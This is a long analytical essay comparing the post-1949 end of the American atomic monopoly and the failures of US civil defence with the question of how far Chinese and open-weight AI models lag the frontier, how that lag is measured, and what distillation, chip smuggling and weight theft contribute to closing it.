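On the day of that announcement Truman also ordered a review of national strategy. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), which resulted from that review, reached him in April. It called for a rapid build-up of American and allied forces, conventional as well as atomic, but gave no total cost. Truman asked for an estimate and left his defence budget at roughly $13 billion.

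On 25 June 1950 North Korea invaded the South. Truman adopted the conclusions of NSC 68 at the end of September, and Congress voted money on a scale few had thought possible in the spring. Federal budget records show national defence spending rising from about $14 billion in fiscal year 1950 to $53 billion in 1953. The armed forces grew from about 1.5 million people in mid-1950 to 3.6 million two years later. In October Truman approved a second, much larger expansion of atomic production, and in January 1951 he signed a civil defence law.

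The Soviet test led to the hydrogen bomb decision and, together with the communist victory in China, to the writing of NSC 68. Rearmament came with the Korean War. Truman had known about the Soviet bomb for nine months before the war without agreeing to anything on that scale, and officials who wanted a larger army had failed to get it with the news of the test alone. The rearmament was also partly an indirect result of the test, because Stalin's new confidence after it was among the reasons he approved the invasion of South Korea.

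### How much of the lead survived

The American figures below are from the official series that the Department of Energy declassified. The later Soviet figures are estimates by the nuclear analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, and are much less certain. The last column gives the American intelligence forecast printed in NSC 68.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs, later estimate | Soviet bombs by mid-year, NSC 68 forecast |
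|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 10–20 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | 25–45 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 45–90 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 70–135 |

The United States had about sixty times as many bombs as the Soviet Union in 1950 and about ten times as many in 1953. Yet its numerical lead grew from 169 bombs to more than a thousand. The Korean War contributed less to this lead than the timing suggests. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Ninth Semiannual Report to the Congress* describes 1950 as a year of running existing plants at full capacity while planning new ones. The first of the big new reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina, did not start until the end of 1953. Most of the bombs in the table must therefore have come from earlier plants and more efficient designs.

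After failing to expect a Soviet bomb so soon, American analysts overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would have a bomber force to deliver it. On 6 October 1949, less than six weeks after the explosion, Air Force intelligence sent the service's planners an estimate that Soviet aircraft could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return, and could reach targets farther east on one-way missions. The estimate may have been reasonable about the aircraft's range, but the Soviet Union had just set off its only bomb. It did not drop one from an aircraft until October 1951, and its armed forces received their first production model in 1953. Norris and Kristensen's figure of 25 bombs for 1951 probably includes many that were not ready for use, since Burr counts only a handful as deliverable at the end of that year.

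NSC 68's forecast of Soviet bomb numbers was two to four times too high for 1950 but reasonable for 1953, so the larger error was in estimating the Soviet ability to deliver them. The Air Force stood to gain from a strong opponent, and the analysts had just suffered for underestimating one. Overestimating was the safer mistake for anyone deciding whether to build radar or shelters. But NSC 68 treated 1954, when it expected the Soviet Union to have 200 bombs, as the date by which a surprise attack could do the United States serious damage. American superiority therefore seemed due to end by then as well, which gave advocates of preventive war a new deadline.

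## Civil defence before and after the Soviet bomb

In the spring of 1950, when NSC 68 named 1954 as the year of danger, American cities were no better prepared for a surprise attack than they had been in 1945, and they had lost their wartime civil defence organisation. Truman had abolished the Office of Civilian Defense on 30 June 1945, sixteen days before the first atomic test. The office had enrolled about 10 million volunteers and never faced an air raid. Nobody took over its work, even as a planning exercise.

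### What protects people from a 20-kiloton bomb

The best evidence came from Japan. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a team of about 1,150 soldiers and civilians, published *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* in June 1946. The report ends with the question of what the bomb would have done to an American city.

The comparison between Hiroshima and American cities was discouraging. The Survey's engineers thought many of Hiroshima's brick and timber buildings were similar to American ones, and the bomb had destroyed or badly damaged the city's multi-storey brick buildings over 3.6 square miles. About 98 percent of New York's buildings were wood, brick or stucco. During the day, Manhattan held 145,000 people per square mile, four times as many as the centre of Hiroshima.

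The evidence also showed that cover and distance saved lives. At Nagasaki a few hundred people in tunnel shelters survived, including some close to ground zero, the point directly beneath the explosion. At Hiroshima, 3,600 feet from ground zero, gamma rays caused no apparent illness among people inside a concrete building, while people in wooden buildings at a similar distance fell ill. About six inches of concrete halve the gamma dose from the explosion itself, and each further six inches halve it again, so three feet reduce it to roughly one sixty-fourth.

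A shelter is useful only to people who are inside it when the bomb explodes, because the heat arrives instantly and the blast within seconds. According to *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, the all-clear had sounded 45 minutes before the Hiroshima explosion, and people there had stopped worrying about small groups of aircraft. Many workers and schoolchildren were outdoors. If observers report a bomber 150 miles away flying at 300 miles an hour, the city has half an hour, enough time for people to reach a shelter down the street.

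Half an hour is not enough to evacuate a city. Manhattan had about 1.5 million more people by day than at night, and getting them home took a good part of the evening even on an undamaged transport system. Evacuation therefore requires a crisis that builds up over days, a government willing to alarm everyone, and somewhere for people to go.

Dispersal needs no warning because it makes the target smaller before an attack. If a bomb wrecks brick buildings over 3.6 square miles, the damage reaches about 1.1 miles from the centre of the blast, so one bomb cannot destroy two brick factories more than 2.2 miles apart. In Hiroshima, the major factories on the edge of the city escaped serious damage, but the bomb crippled the medical facilities in the centre. A more powerful bomb killed half as many people in Nagasaki, which the Survey attributed mainly to the city's scattered built-up areas. The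 hills between those areas also helped, but few American cities had similar terrain.

Some measures take much longer to put in place than others. The figures below are rough estimates, except for the time Britain took to organise its local services and the length of the shelter programme American officials proposed in 1950.

| Measure | Time to put in place | Notice needed to use it |
|---|---|---|
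| Simple shelters of earth and timber | Weeks | Minutes |
| Evacuation plans | About a year | Many hours or days |
| Network of aircraft observers | One to three years | None |
| Public shelters in the main target cities | Three years or more | Minutes |
| Trained rescue, fire and medical services | Four years in Britain | Some hours, to call people in |
| Dispersed industry and stronger buildings | Decades | None |

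### The plans of 1946 to 1948

The Survey recommended nearly all these measures and wanted the government to begin "now, if their cost is not to be prohibitive". It called for a national civil defence organisation with mobile rescue and fire-fighting units, plans for evacuation and shelter, and reserve stocks of medical supplies and other critical goods. It gave no total cost, but it did estimate the cost of stronger buildings, one of the slowest measures. Judging by earthquake-resistant construction in California, buildings that could protect their contents 2,000 feet from a Hiroshima-type bomb would cost perhaps 10 to 15 percent more than ordinary ones. Some dispersal would cost nothing, since the Veterans' Administration was already building hospitals and could choose better sites for them.

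The army had meanwhile been studying who should run civil defence. In a confidential report of April 1946, staff of its Provost Marshal General proposed a permanent agency within the War Department. They admired the British system and wanted one national authority with power to give orders. *U.S. Civil Defense Before 1950* (Jordan, 1966), a history written for the Pentagon's civil defence office, describes this study as the first of three military attempts to interest the government in the subject.

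A board of generals under Harold Bull made the second study, hearing 59 witnesses and finishing in February 1947. It recommended a civilian agency under the future secretary of defense, with states and cities running local services and soldiers helping only in dire emergencies. The generals described civil defence problems as civilian in nature and did not want the armed forces distracted from fighting. They left the location of industry, protective building and evacuation policy to a cabinet-level board, and did not address the cost.

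Bull's board asked for a presidential directive so that the War Department could continue planning in the meantime, but Truman did not issue one. In 1947 he was busy with the law that reorganised the armed forces. He had written to Patterson in December 1946 that he had "strong ideas" about decentralising industry and protecting the great cities, and that he wanted a conference on the subject, but he did not follow this up. The Bull report stayed secret for almost a year, until Forrestal released it in February 1948.

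Forrestal then recruited Russell Hopley, president of a Nebraska telephone company, to turn these principles into a working plan. Hopley's Office of Civil Defense Planning (1948) called civil defence the "missing link" in the national defence structure. Its report ran to 301 pages, most of them job descriptions for state and local organisations, including wardens, rescue squads and fire services. A federal office, preferably under the secretary of defense, would supply training and guidance. Governors and mayors would run operations, and volunteers would do most of the work.

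The Hopley plan was much stronger on organisation than on reducing the damage a bomb would do. Forrestal's instructions had excluded the relocation of industry because the law gave that job to the National Security Resources Board (NSRB), a small body that advised the president on mobilising the economy for war. Relocation was the slowest measure of all, and the NSRB had no power to tell anyone where to build.

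### Why the Hopley plan failed

Forrestal sent the report to the other departments on 9 November 1948 and published it four days later, before they could comment. Hopley's staff had already posted several hundred copies to states, cities and interested organisations. Jordan thinks Forrestal was trying to create public pressure for the plan. Civilian officials suspected that the military wanted a base from which to control the country in wartime. The broadcaster Walter Winchell told his listeners that the plan was the greatest internal threat to American liberty since the British burned the White House.

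This fear was largely misplaced. The plan put governors in charge, and the navy, the air force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all opposed placing the new agency in the Defense Department. The army worried that it would have to pay for civil defence out of its own budget. But Forrestal had given civilian officials little reason to trust him, and they had no time to read the 301-page plan carefully.

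On 3 March 1949 Truman rejected the proposal for a permanent office and gave the NSRB responsibility for civil defence planning. He wrote that the country needed peacetime planning and preparation, not "a full-scale civil defense program". Jordan finds that neither the military nor the president's staff expected an air attack soon. Intelligence analysts expected the first Soviet bomb in mid-1953, so waiting seemed to carry little risk, and the defence budget was tight.

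The NSRB later drew up eleven objections to the Hopley plan. Several were sensible. The plan said little about big urban areas that crossed state lines, did not compare needs with available resources, and left it unclear who was responsible for what. Other objections reflected badly on the NSRB. It complained that the plan treated dispersal inadequately, although dispersal was the NSRB's own job, and that the plan did not consider the effects of weapons, which the NSRB believed had yet to be determined.

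Uncertainty about those effects hindered planning. A mayor could not decide how thick a shelter wall should be without figures for blast and radiation at different distances, and the government did not publish a full technical handbook until August 1950. But secrecy explains only part of the delay. The Survey had published enough in 1946 for a city to start storing medical supplies outside its centre, or to require concrete stairwells and fire walls in new buildings.

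The NSRB was also a poor choice for the job. It had no permanent chairman from December 1948 to April 1950, because the Senate would not confirm Truman's nominee. In September 1949 eight of its staff worked on civil defence. It had passed the largest task, planning for wartime disaster relief, to the Federal Works Agency, which became part of the new General Services Administration four weeks later.

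### After the Soviet test

A week before Truman announced the Soviet test, the air force finished a trial of volunteer aircraft observers in ten north-eastern states. After about ten weeks of recruiting, it had 11,530 people at 539 posts, short of its goal of 25,000 at 1,195. This was a good start for peacetime, and the network kept growing. By June 1950, according to figures in Jordan, the air force had enrolled about 60 percent of the supervisors it needed. Warning was the part of civil defence that made steady progress, probably because the military ran it and already knew how to do so.

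The Soviet test changed civil defence very little. On 5 October 1949 the NSRB told state governors that it could not yet give them all the information they needed, and suggested they concentrate on plans for peacetime disasters. Three days later John F. Kennedy, then a young congressman, wrote to Truman that only one official was working full time on wartime disaster relief, and warned of an "atomic Pearl Harbor". Jordan considers Kennedy's criticism somewhat unfair, because the General Services Administration had nobody who knew about civil defence and had asked the NSRB for an expert in mid-July. But the NSRB took until about the end of September to send one.

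City governments were the angriest. At congressional hearings in early 1950, Elmer Robinson, the mayor of San Francisco, said that the official literature offered no direct instructions except to "lick your wounds, nurse your injuries, and die". The cities would suffer the attack, but federal planners insisted on dealing with them through the governors. They did so because Fiorello La Guardia, the first head of the Office of Civilian Defense, had infuriated the states during the Second World War by going straight to the mayors. Jordan points out that La Guardia's method had also quickly built a fairly effective protective service.

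In June 1950 James Gobbel, who was planning disaster relief at the General Services Administration, sent the NSRB fourteen questions. He asked how the government would divide responsibility with the states, who would pay, and what its policies were on shelters and evacuation. The NSRB replied on 5 July without answering any of them, so nearly five years after Hiroshima Gobbel was planning relief without knowing whether people were supposed to take shelter or evacuate.

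By then the Korean War had begun. Jordan counted 506 items on civil defence in the New York Times from 1946 to 1950, and more than 70 percent appeared in the last six months. States and cities started recruiting volunteers without waiting for Washington. W. Stuart Symington, the NSRB's new chairman, had promised a national plan by September but had nothing usable. He turned to Colonel Barnet Beers, who had worked on all three earlier military studies. Beers's small staff produced a plan within weeks by condensing Hopley's, and Truman sent it to Congress on 18 September.

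According to people who worked at the NSRB, Paul Larsen, who ran civil defence there until that month, wanted a much larger programme later, with blast shelters for the whole population at a cost of several tens of billions of dollars, far more than the annual defence budget. Jordan found no written version of the scheme and was not surprised.

In December the administration presented a three-year programme estimated to cost about $3.1 billion, or roughly $20 for each American, with the federal government paying 54 percent. Public shelters accounted for $2.25 billion. Most of the rest was for stocks of medical and other supplies, rescue and fire equipment, and the costs of local staff and volunteers.

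Congress passed the Federal Civil Defense Act in about a month, with one vote against it in the House, and Truman signed it on 12 January 1951. The act created a permanent Federal Civil Defense Administration and gave its head sweeping emergency powers, but it vested responsibility "primarily in the several States and their political subdivisions". The federal government could pay half the cost of shelters, but it could not buy land for them or contribute to projects that had another purpose. Members of Congress had feared that cities would use civil defence to get federal money for subways and underground garages.

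The federal government was wrong to pay only for structures that served solely as shelters. A garage that doubled as a shelter would have been useful even if war never came, so cities would have had a reason to build and maintain it. The restriction excluded the shelters most likely to last if political support for civil defence changed.

The mood changed almost immediately. When the administration asked for money, Congress refused most of it:

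| Fiscal years | President | Requested | Voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–53 | Truman | More than $1.5 billion | $150.1 million |
| 1954–58 | Eisenhower | $564.3 million | $296.1 million |

More than half of Truman's request was for shelters, but Congress voted no money for them. Eisenhower requested no shelter money in these years. The $150 million that Truman received over three years was less than a third of 1 percent of what the United States spent on defence in 1953 alone. Over all eight years, nearly half the appropriations went to emergency stockpiles.

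Jordan argues that the administration never wanted an operating civil defence organisation. In Jordan's view, the act was a concession to public pressure that let officials get on with rearmament, which they considered more urgent. The wording of the act supports this, because it gave the main responsibility to the governments with the least money. The argument fits Truman's budget requests less well, since a president who wanted only a gesture had no need to ask Congress for $1.5 billion.

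### Whether the quiet years were wasted

Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wrote in 1950 that the United States had "wasted five precious years". The British example supports this complaint. Britain announced its air raid precautions department in July 1935, when war was only a possibility. This gave Britain more than four years, almost exactly as long as the American monopoly lasted, to test procedures, store equipment and get the public used to the idea.

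The United States could have started later and still been ready in time. At the British pace, a programme that began when Truman rejected the Hopley plan in March 1949 would have been ready in the spring of 1953, about when the Soviet armed forces received their first production bombs. One that began with the act of January 1951 would have been ready in early 1955. The delay therefore set the country's readiness back by about two years, at a time when the Soviet threat was small but growing. Jordan thinks the few one-way raids Soviet bombers could have managed in 1950 would have enraged the United States more than they weakened it.

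Civil defence was also short of money rather than time. Congress refused nine-tenths of the money requested at the height of the Korean War, when the Soviet bomb was public knowledge. It would hardly have been more generous in 1947, when the Soviet Union had no bomb and the army itself was short of men. Keeping volunteers would also have been difficult. James Landis, who had succeeded La Guardia at the Office of Civilian Defense, told Bull's board that there was a limit to being an air raid warden, "especially when no bombs are dropping". Wardens recruited in 1946 would probably have drifted away by 1950, although plans, trained instructors and stocks of supplies would have lasted.

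Hydrogen bombs then reduced the value of much that the planners had proposed. The distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of a bomb's energy:

r₂ / r₁ = (E₂ / E₁)^(1/3)

A 10-megaton bomb has 500 times the energy of a 20-kiloton one, so its blast reaches about eight times as far and covers more than sixty times the area. The Hiroshima bomb wrecked multi-storey brick buildings over 3.6 square miles. A 10-megaton bomb would wreck them over more than 200 square miles, in comparison with New York City's total area of 323. Moving a factory three miles to the edge of town would no longer protect it, and mobile rescue teams based in the suburbs would be among the casualties. Fallout, the radioactive dust from bombs that explode near the ground, could also endanger people far beyond the blast.

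The work would have lost its value gradually. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb of this type in late 1955 and needed time to build a force of them. Strong buildings would still have saved people farther from the explosion, and shelters with thick walls or earth cover give good protection against fallout. Factories in separate towns would still have been harder to destroy than factories in one city. The Survey had warned that defensive measures would be "ineffectual palliatives" against full and sustained attacks and would help mainly against partial ones, but a partial attack was all the Soviet Union could manage for most of the 1950s. A programme ready by 1953 would therefore have been highly useful for perhaps five years before it lost most of its value in the largest cities.

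Whether five years of protection justified the price depends on how likely war was. A modest guess is that the $3.1 billion programme would have saved half a million lives in an attack, since an exercise in September 1950 assumed that three bombs on Chicago would kill or injure 250,000 people. If the chance of an attack was one in fifty, the programme would have cost $310,000 per life it could expect to save, a very high price in 1950. If the chance was one in five, it would have cost $31,000. Officials who thought war was remote therefore had a reasonable case against a large shelter programme, but those who signed NSC 68 did not.

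Cheap measures, such as Brodie's proposal to place new factories with care, are easier to justify, but they would have worked slowly. If a city replaced 2 percent of its buildings a year, a stricter building code would have improved only about 8 percent of them in four years, although those buildings would have stood for decades. The government could also have written its evacuation and shelter policy before 1950 and kept medical stocks outside the likely targets. These measures required an official with the authority to decide where federal hospitals went and what mayors should tell people to do, and Truman had not given anyone that authority.

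## How long a frontier AI lead lasts and how well it can be estimated

American companies lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and anyone planning around that lead has to estimate how long others will need to catch up, as ORE did in 1946. Most frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time, come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

A planner has to watch two groups of followers. One is rival national developers, which today means Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The other is anyone able to download a model. A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that contain what it has learned. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access, while anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier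 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards.

Chinese models and open-weight models overlap, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. But Alibaba sells access to some of its models without releasing the weights, and Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026. The lag of open-weight models shows roughly when a criminal gang could have a capability. A rival government could have it sooner, because a laboratory can use a model before releasing it.

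Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. But as of August 2025, models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the American research group Epoch AI.

### How to calculate a lag in months

Evaluators give the leader's and the follower's models the same benchmark, a set of tasks with a score. They then look up when a leading model first did as well as the follower's:

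L = t − T(s)

Here t is the day the follower's model came out, s is its score, and T(s) is the first day on which a leading model scored at least s. Raschka (2026) used this method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which put it 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first leading model to score at least that high.

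By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so lags measured at release are shorter than the average over time. They also cover only scores that open-weight models have already matched. The leading score on 3 December was 368, and nobody could yet measure how long open-weight models would take to reach it.

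The estimated lag is sensitive to small errors in the scores. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the May 2026 data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, which gives a lag of five months. But the margin of error for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3. OpenAI's GPT-5 had matched the low end more than eight months earlier, while the high end would put Kimi K2.6 ahead of every closed model listed at that date. These extremes overstate the uncertainty, because much of the error probably moves all the scores together, but the plausible range around five months is still fairly wide.

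### The estimates of 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI used the ECI to calculate how far open-weight models had lagged on average since January. A month earlier CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own suite of benchmarks. AISI measured only cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Barry did the same in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an Epoch AI index. The writer Dan Wang compared American and Chinese laboratories in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* but gave no method.

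| Source | Date | Follower | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Several fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 (from Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (from Z.ai) | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
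| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | Chinese laboratories | No method given | 6 to 9 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 3 months |

Estimates of the lead differ mostly because they use different tests. For example, AISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and it did about as well as a closed model released five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not the best at the time. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind across several fields. AISI treats its simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what a real attacker does.

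Epoch AI's average lag of four months is shorter than the lags calculated from its own scores for two recent models. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release, and its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, was nearly six months behind. Epoch AI may have counted near-ties as matches. It also describes the average gap of 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A follower can therefore be four months behind by one measure and still need to make progress that took a leading company about twice as long.

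The figures do not show a clear trend either. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag of open-weight models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities was shrinking. A planner in December 2026 could reasonably assume that open-weight models are three to eight months behind and that leading Chinese laboratories are about as far behind.

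### Where the measurements mislead

Public benchmarks tend to make followers look closer to the leader than they are. A developer can train a model on the published questions, or on very similar ones, which raises its score more than its general ability. Leading companies can do this too, but a follower that wants to look competitive has more reason to. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that the benchmark results at Kimi K3's launch seemed to put it level with American models that were 7 to 49 days old. Raschka found a lag of 95 days, although part of that was the wait between the mid-July launch and the release of the weights.

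An unusual test is harder to prepare for. In September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, compared with four months on its general index in May. There is also some bias toward overstating the lead. AISI thinks it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

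Unreleased models hide the leader's real position. A laboratory may use a model internally for months before the public sees it, so the true lag between two laboratories is

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Suppose the public lag is three months, but the American company held its model back for three months before release and the Chinese company held its own back for one. The true lag is then five months. Outsiders rarely know either delay. Correcting for these delays matters for rivalry between states, because a government may have access to its companies' unreleased models. It matters less to a hospital trying to protect its computers, because the hospital needs to know when attackers in general will have the capability.

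An average can also miss the capability that matters most. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only about three months behind the frontier in general ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested, among other things, whether models could turn a known weakness into a working attack. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. A planner worried about hacking who read only the general index would have overestimated Kimi K3's ability.

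Even an accurate estimate of the cyber lag can mislead, because a model can be dangerous without matching the frontier. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which Barry placed six to seven months behind, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders most need to know whether a freely available model can do a particular kind of damage yet, and a lag in months is only indirect evidence of that.

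### How past forecasts did

Most public statements about the Chinese lag describe its current size but do not predict when it will end. They can still be tested as forecasts by assuming that the speaker expected the lag to last. The table lists some of the better-known statements.

| Date | Who | Statement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the Chinese company iFlytek | Its model would beat ChatGPT in Chinese and equal it in English by October | The company announced that it had succeeded, but had not defined a test in advance |
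| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba | China was about two years behind | Wrong: nine months later DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | The United States was two or three years ahead | Wrong, for the same reason |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project | The leading Chinese developer would be about six months behind in mid-2026 | About right: measured lags were three to eight months |
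| April 2026 | Epoch AI | The gap was unlikely to narrow much in two or three years | Right so far |
| July 2026 | Analysts in the South China Morning Post | Kimi K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks" | 95 days for Kimi K3, 64 for its successor |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind | Too early to say |

The July forecast comes from Shen (2026), *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, and the November one from Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The July forecast is almost impossible to refute, since 64 days is about nine weeks.

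Like the ORE forecasts, the statements of 2024 put the rival much too far behind. If China had stayed two years behind, its companies would not have matched the best American models of April 2024 until the spring of 2026, but DeepSeek-R1 surpassed them in January 2025. A chart in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, shows the best Chinese model roughly 26 ECI points behind the best American one in September 2023 and 3 points behind in January 2025.

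Anyone who extrapolated that line at the time would have predicted a Chinese lead within months. That would also have been wrong, since the gap was back to about 9 points by November 2025. The gap was smallest soon after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This was a large improvement that other companies could copy with relatively little computing power. A lead is probably least secure just after a discovery like this, and such discoveries are very hard to forecast.

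*AI 2027* did better partly because it based its forecast on computing power. It predicted that China would have about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States. One good forecast is weak evidence of reliability, but computing power changes more slowly than benchmark rankings.

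### What followers get from the leader

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese companies have still stayed within months of the frontier, partly through their own engineering and partly by drawing on the work of the companies ahead of them.

**Distillation** is training one model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but most American developers forbid competitors to do it with theirs. Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese firms, which it says used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 28.8 million of them to operators linked to Alibaba and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly switched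 nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. SCSP stresses that these are Anthropic's allegations, and Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its competitors.

Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. It guesses that distillation lets a company reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

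Distillation works less well when the student model is small. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on graduate-level science questions, while models distilled from it scored 62.1 percent with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion. Companies also still need to train their models by trial and error to reason well, which takes their own computing power and expertise.

**Published methods and staff.** A follower saves effort once it knows that something is possible, as the Soviet government did after Hiroshima. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it from limited public information. Researchers also spread ideas when they change jobs and talk to one another. But the leader can learn from followers too, and a company that learns a new method on the day of its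 release may still need three months to train a model with it.

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of these chips through Malaysia. That many chips would help any one Chinese company a good deal, but would not come close to removing China's national disadvantage, since American companies are building single data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars.

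Stealing a model's weights would give a rival the model's full capabilities at once. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by theft or distillation. Citing a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, it says that the leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a state. There is much less public evidence about how much Chinese intelligence has taken, and a skilful theft would show up only as an unexpectedly good Chinese model.

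Nobody has separated these contributions from Chinese companies' own progress. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate the two, and that real Chinese engineering advances also narrowed the gap.

### What the gap would be if the leader slowed down

This uncertainty matters most to people who want the leading companies to slow down for safety. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, published on 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued that such people need to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, based on domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, training environments bought from American suppliers, and Chinese engineers' use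 of American models in their work.

A simple calculation shows why the division matters. Suppose the follower is G months behind at the leader's present pace. If the leader slows to a fraction p of that pace while the follower advances at a fraction f, the follower draws level after

G / (f − p) months, provided that f is greater than p.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower that has been keeping pace, and the leader then slows to half speed. If all the follower's progress is its own, its speed, f, stays at 1 and it catches up in 12 months. If 40 percent of its progress comes from the leader and that part also halves, f falls to 0.8 and catching up takes 20 months. If the leader could also cut off that 40 percent completely, f would fall to 0.6 and catching up would take five years. The 40 percent is invented for this example, and no published measurement could replace it.

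In one respect, the calculation overstates how long a leader that slows down would stay ahead. A follower six months behind can keep learning from models already on sale, so the progress it derives from them would run out only as it drew level, rather than falling as soon as the leader slowed down. Epoch AI also says that copying and distillation mainly help a company catch up, while overtaking requires new ideas of its own. The leader should therefore expect its rival to have more trouble pulling ahead after drawing level.

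Parrack is more confident that the United States could safely slow down, because its advantage in computing power is about nine to one and would remain. Wang puts the advantage at seven to one, close to Epoch AI's figures. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, roughly the square root of the advantage. It could then match the Chinese laboratory's pace with less than a third of its own computing power. This is a good argument if the rival has to make its own progress, but not if it can steal the results. Parrack accepts that the United States cannot rely on the lead until security improves.

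tilmanr and Schaeffer pay particular attention to distillation because it plausibly has a large effect and is easier to stop than most of the other routes. If they are right, the present lag of a few months understates the lead that American companies could have. If Chinese progress is mostly homegrown, stopping distillation would change little.

### Comparison with the 1940s

The Soviet Union depended much less on continued American progress. Once it had the plans of the Nagasaki bomb, its schedule depended on its own industry. If the United States had stopped all its atomic work in 1946, the first Soviet test would probably have come at about the same time. The actual gap was therefore a good estimate of what the gap would have been if the United States had stopped, whereas in AI the two could differ greatly.

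The atomic monopoly also ended with a single event, the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. An AI lead has no such end point, because each new frontier model starts another period of catching up. American companies could stay six months ahead for many years, and the value of that lead would depend on how much AI improved in six months. That amount has been growing. The top ECI score rose 11 points in five months, from 163 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, compared with 8 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

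It is now much easier to measure how advanced a rival is. In 1949 the Air Force's samples showed that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb, but not how many more it had. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published an assessment of Kimi K3 about a week after its launch. Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can check its claims. If American officials had been able to test a Soviet reactor like this in 1947, they would not have kept predicting a Soviet bomb for 1953.

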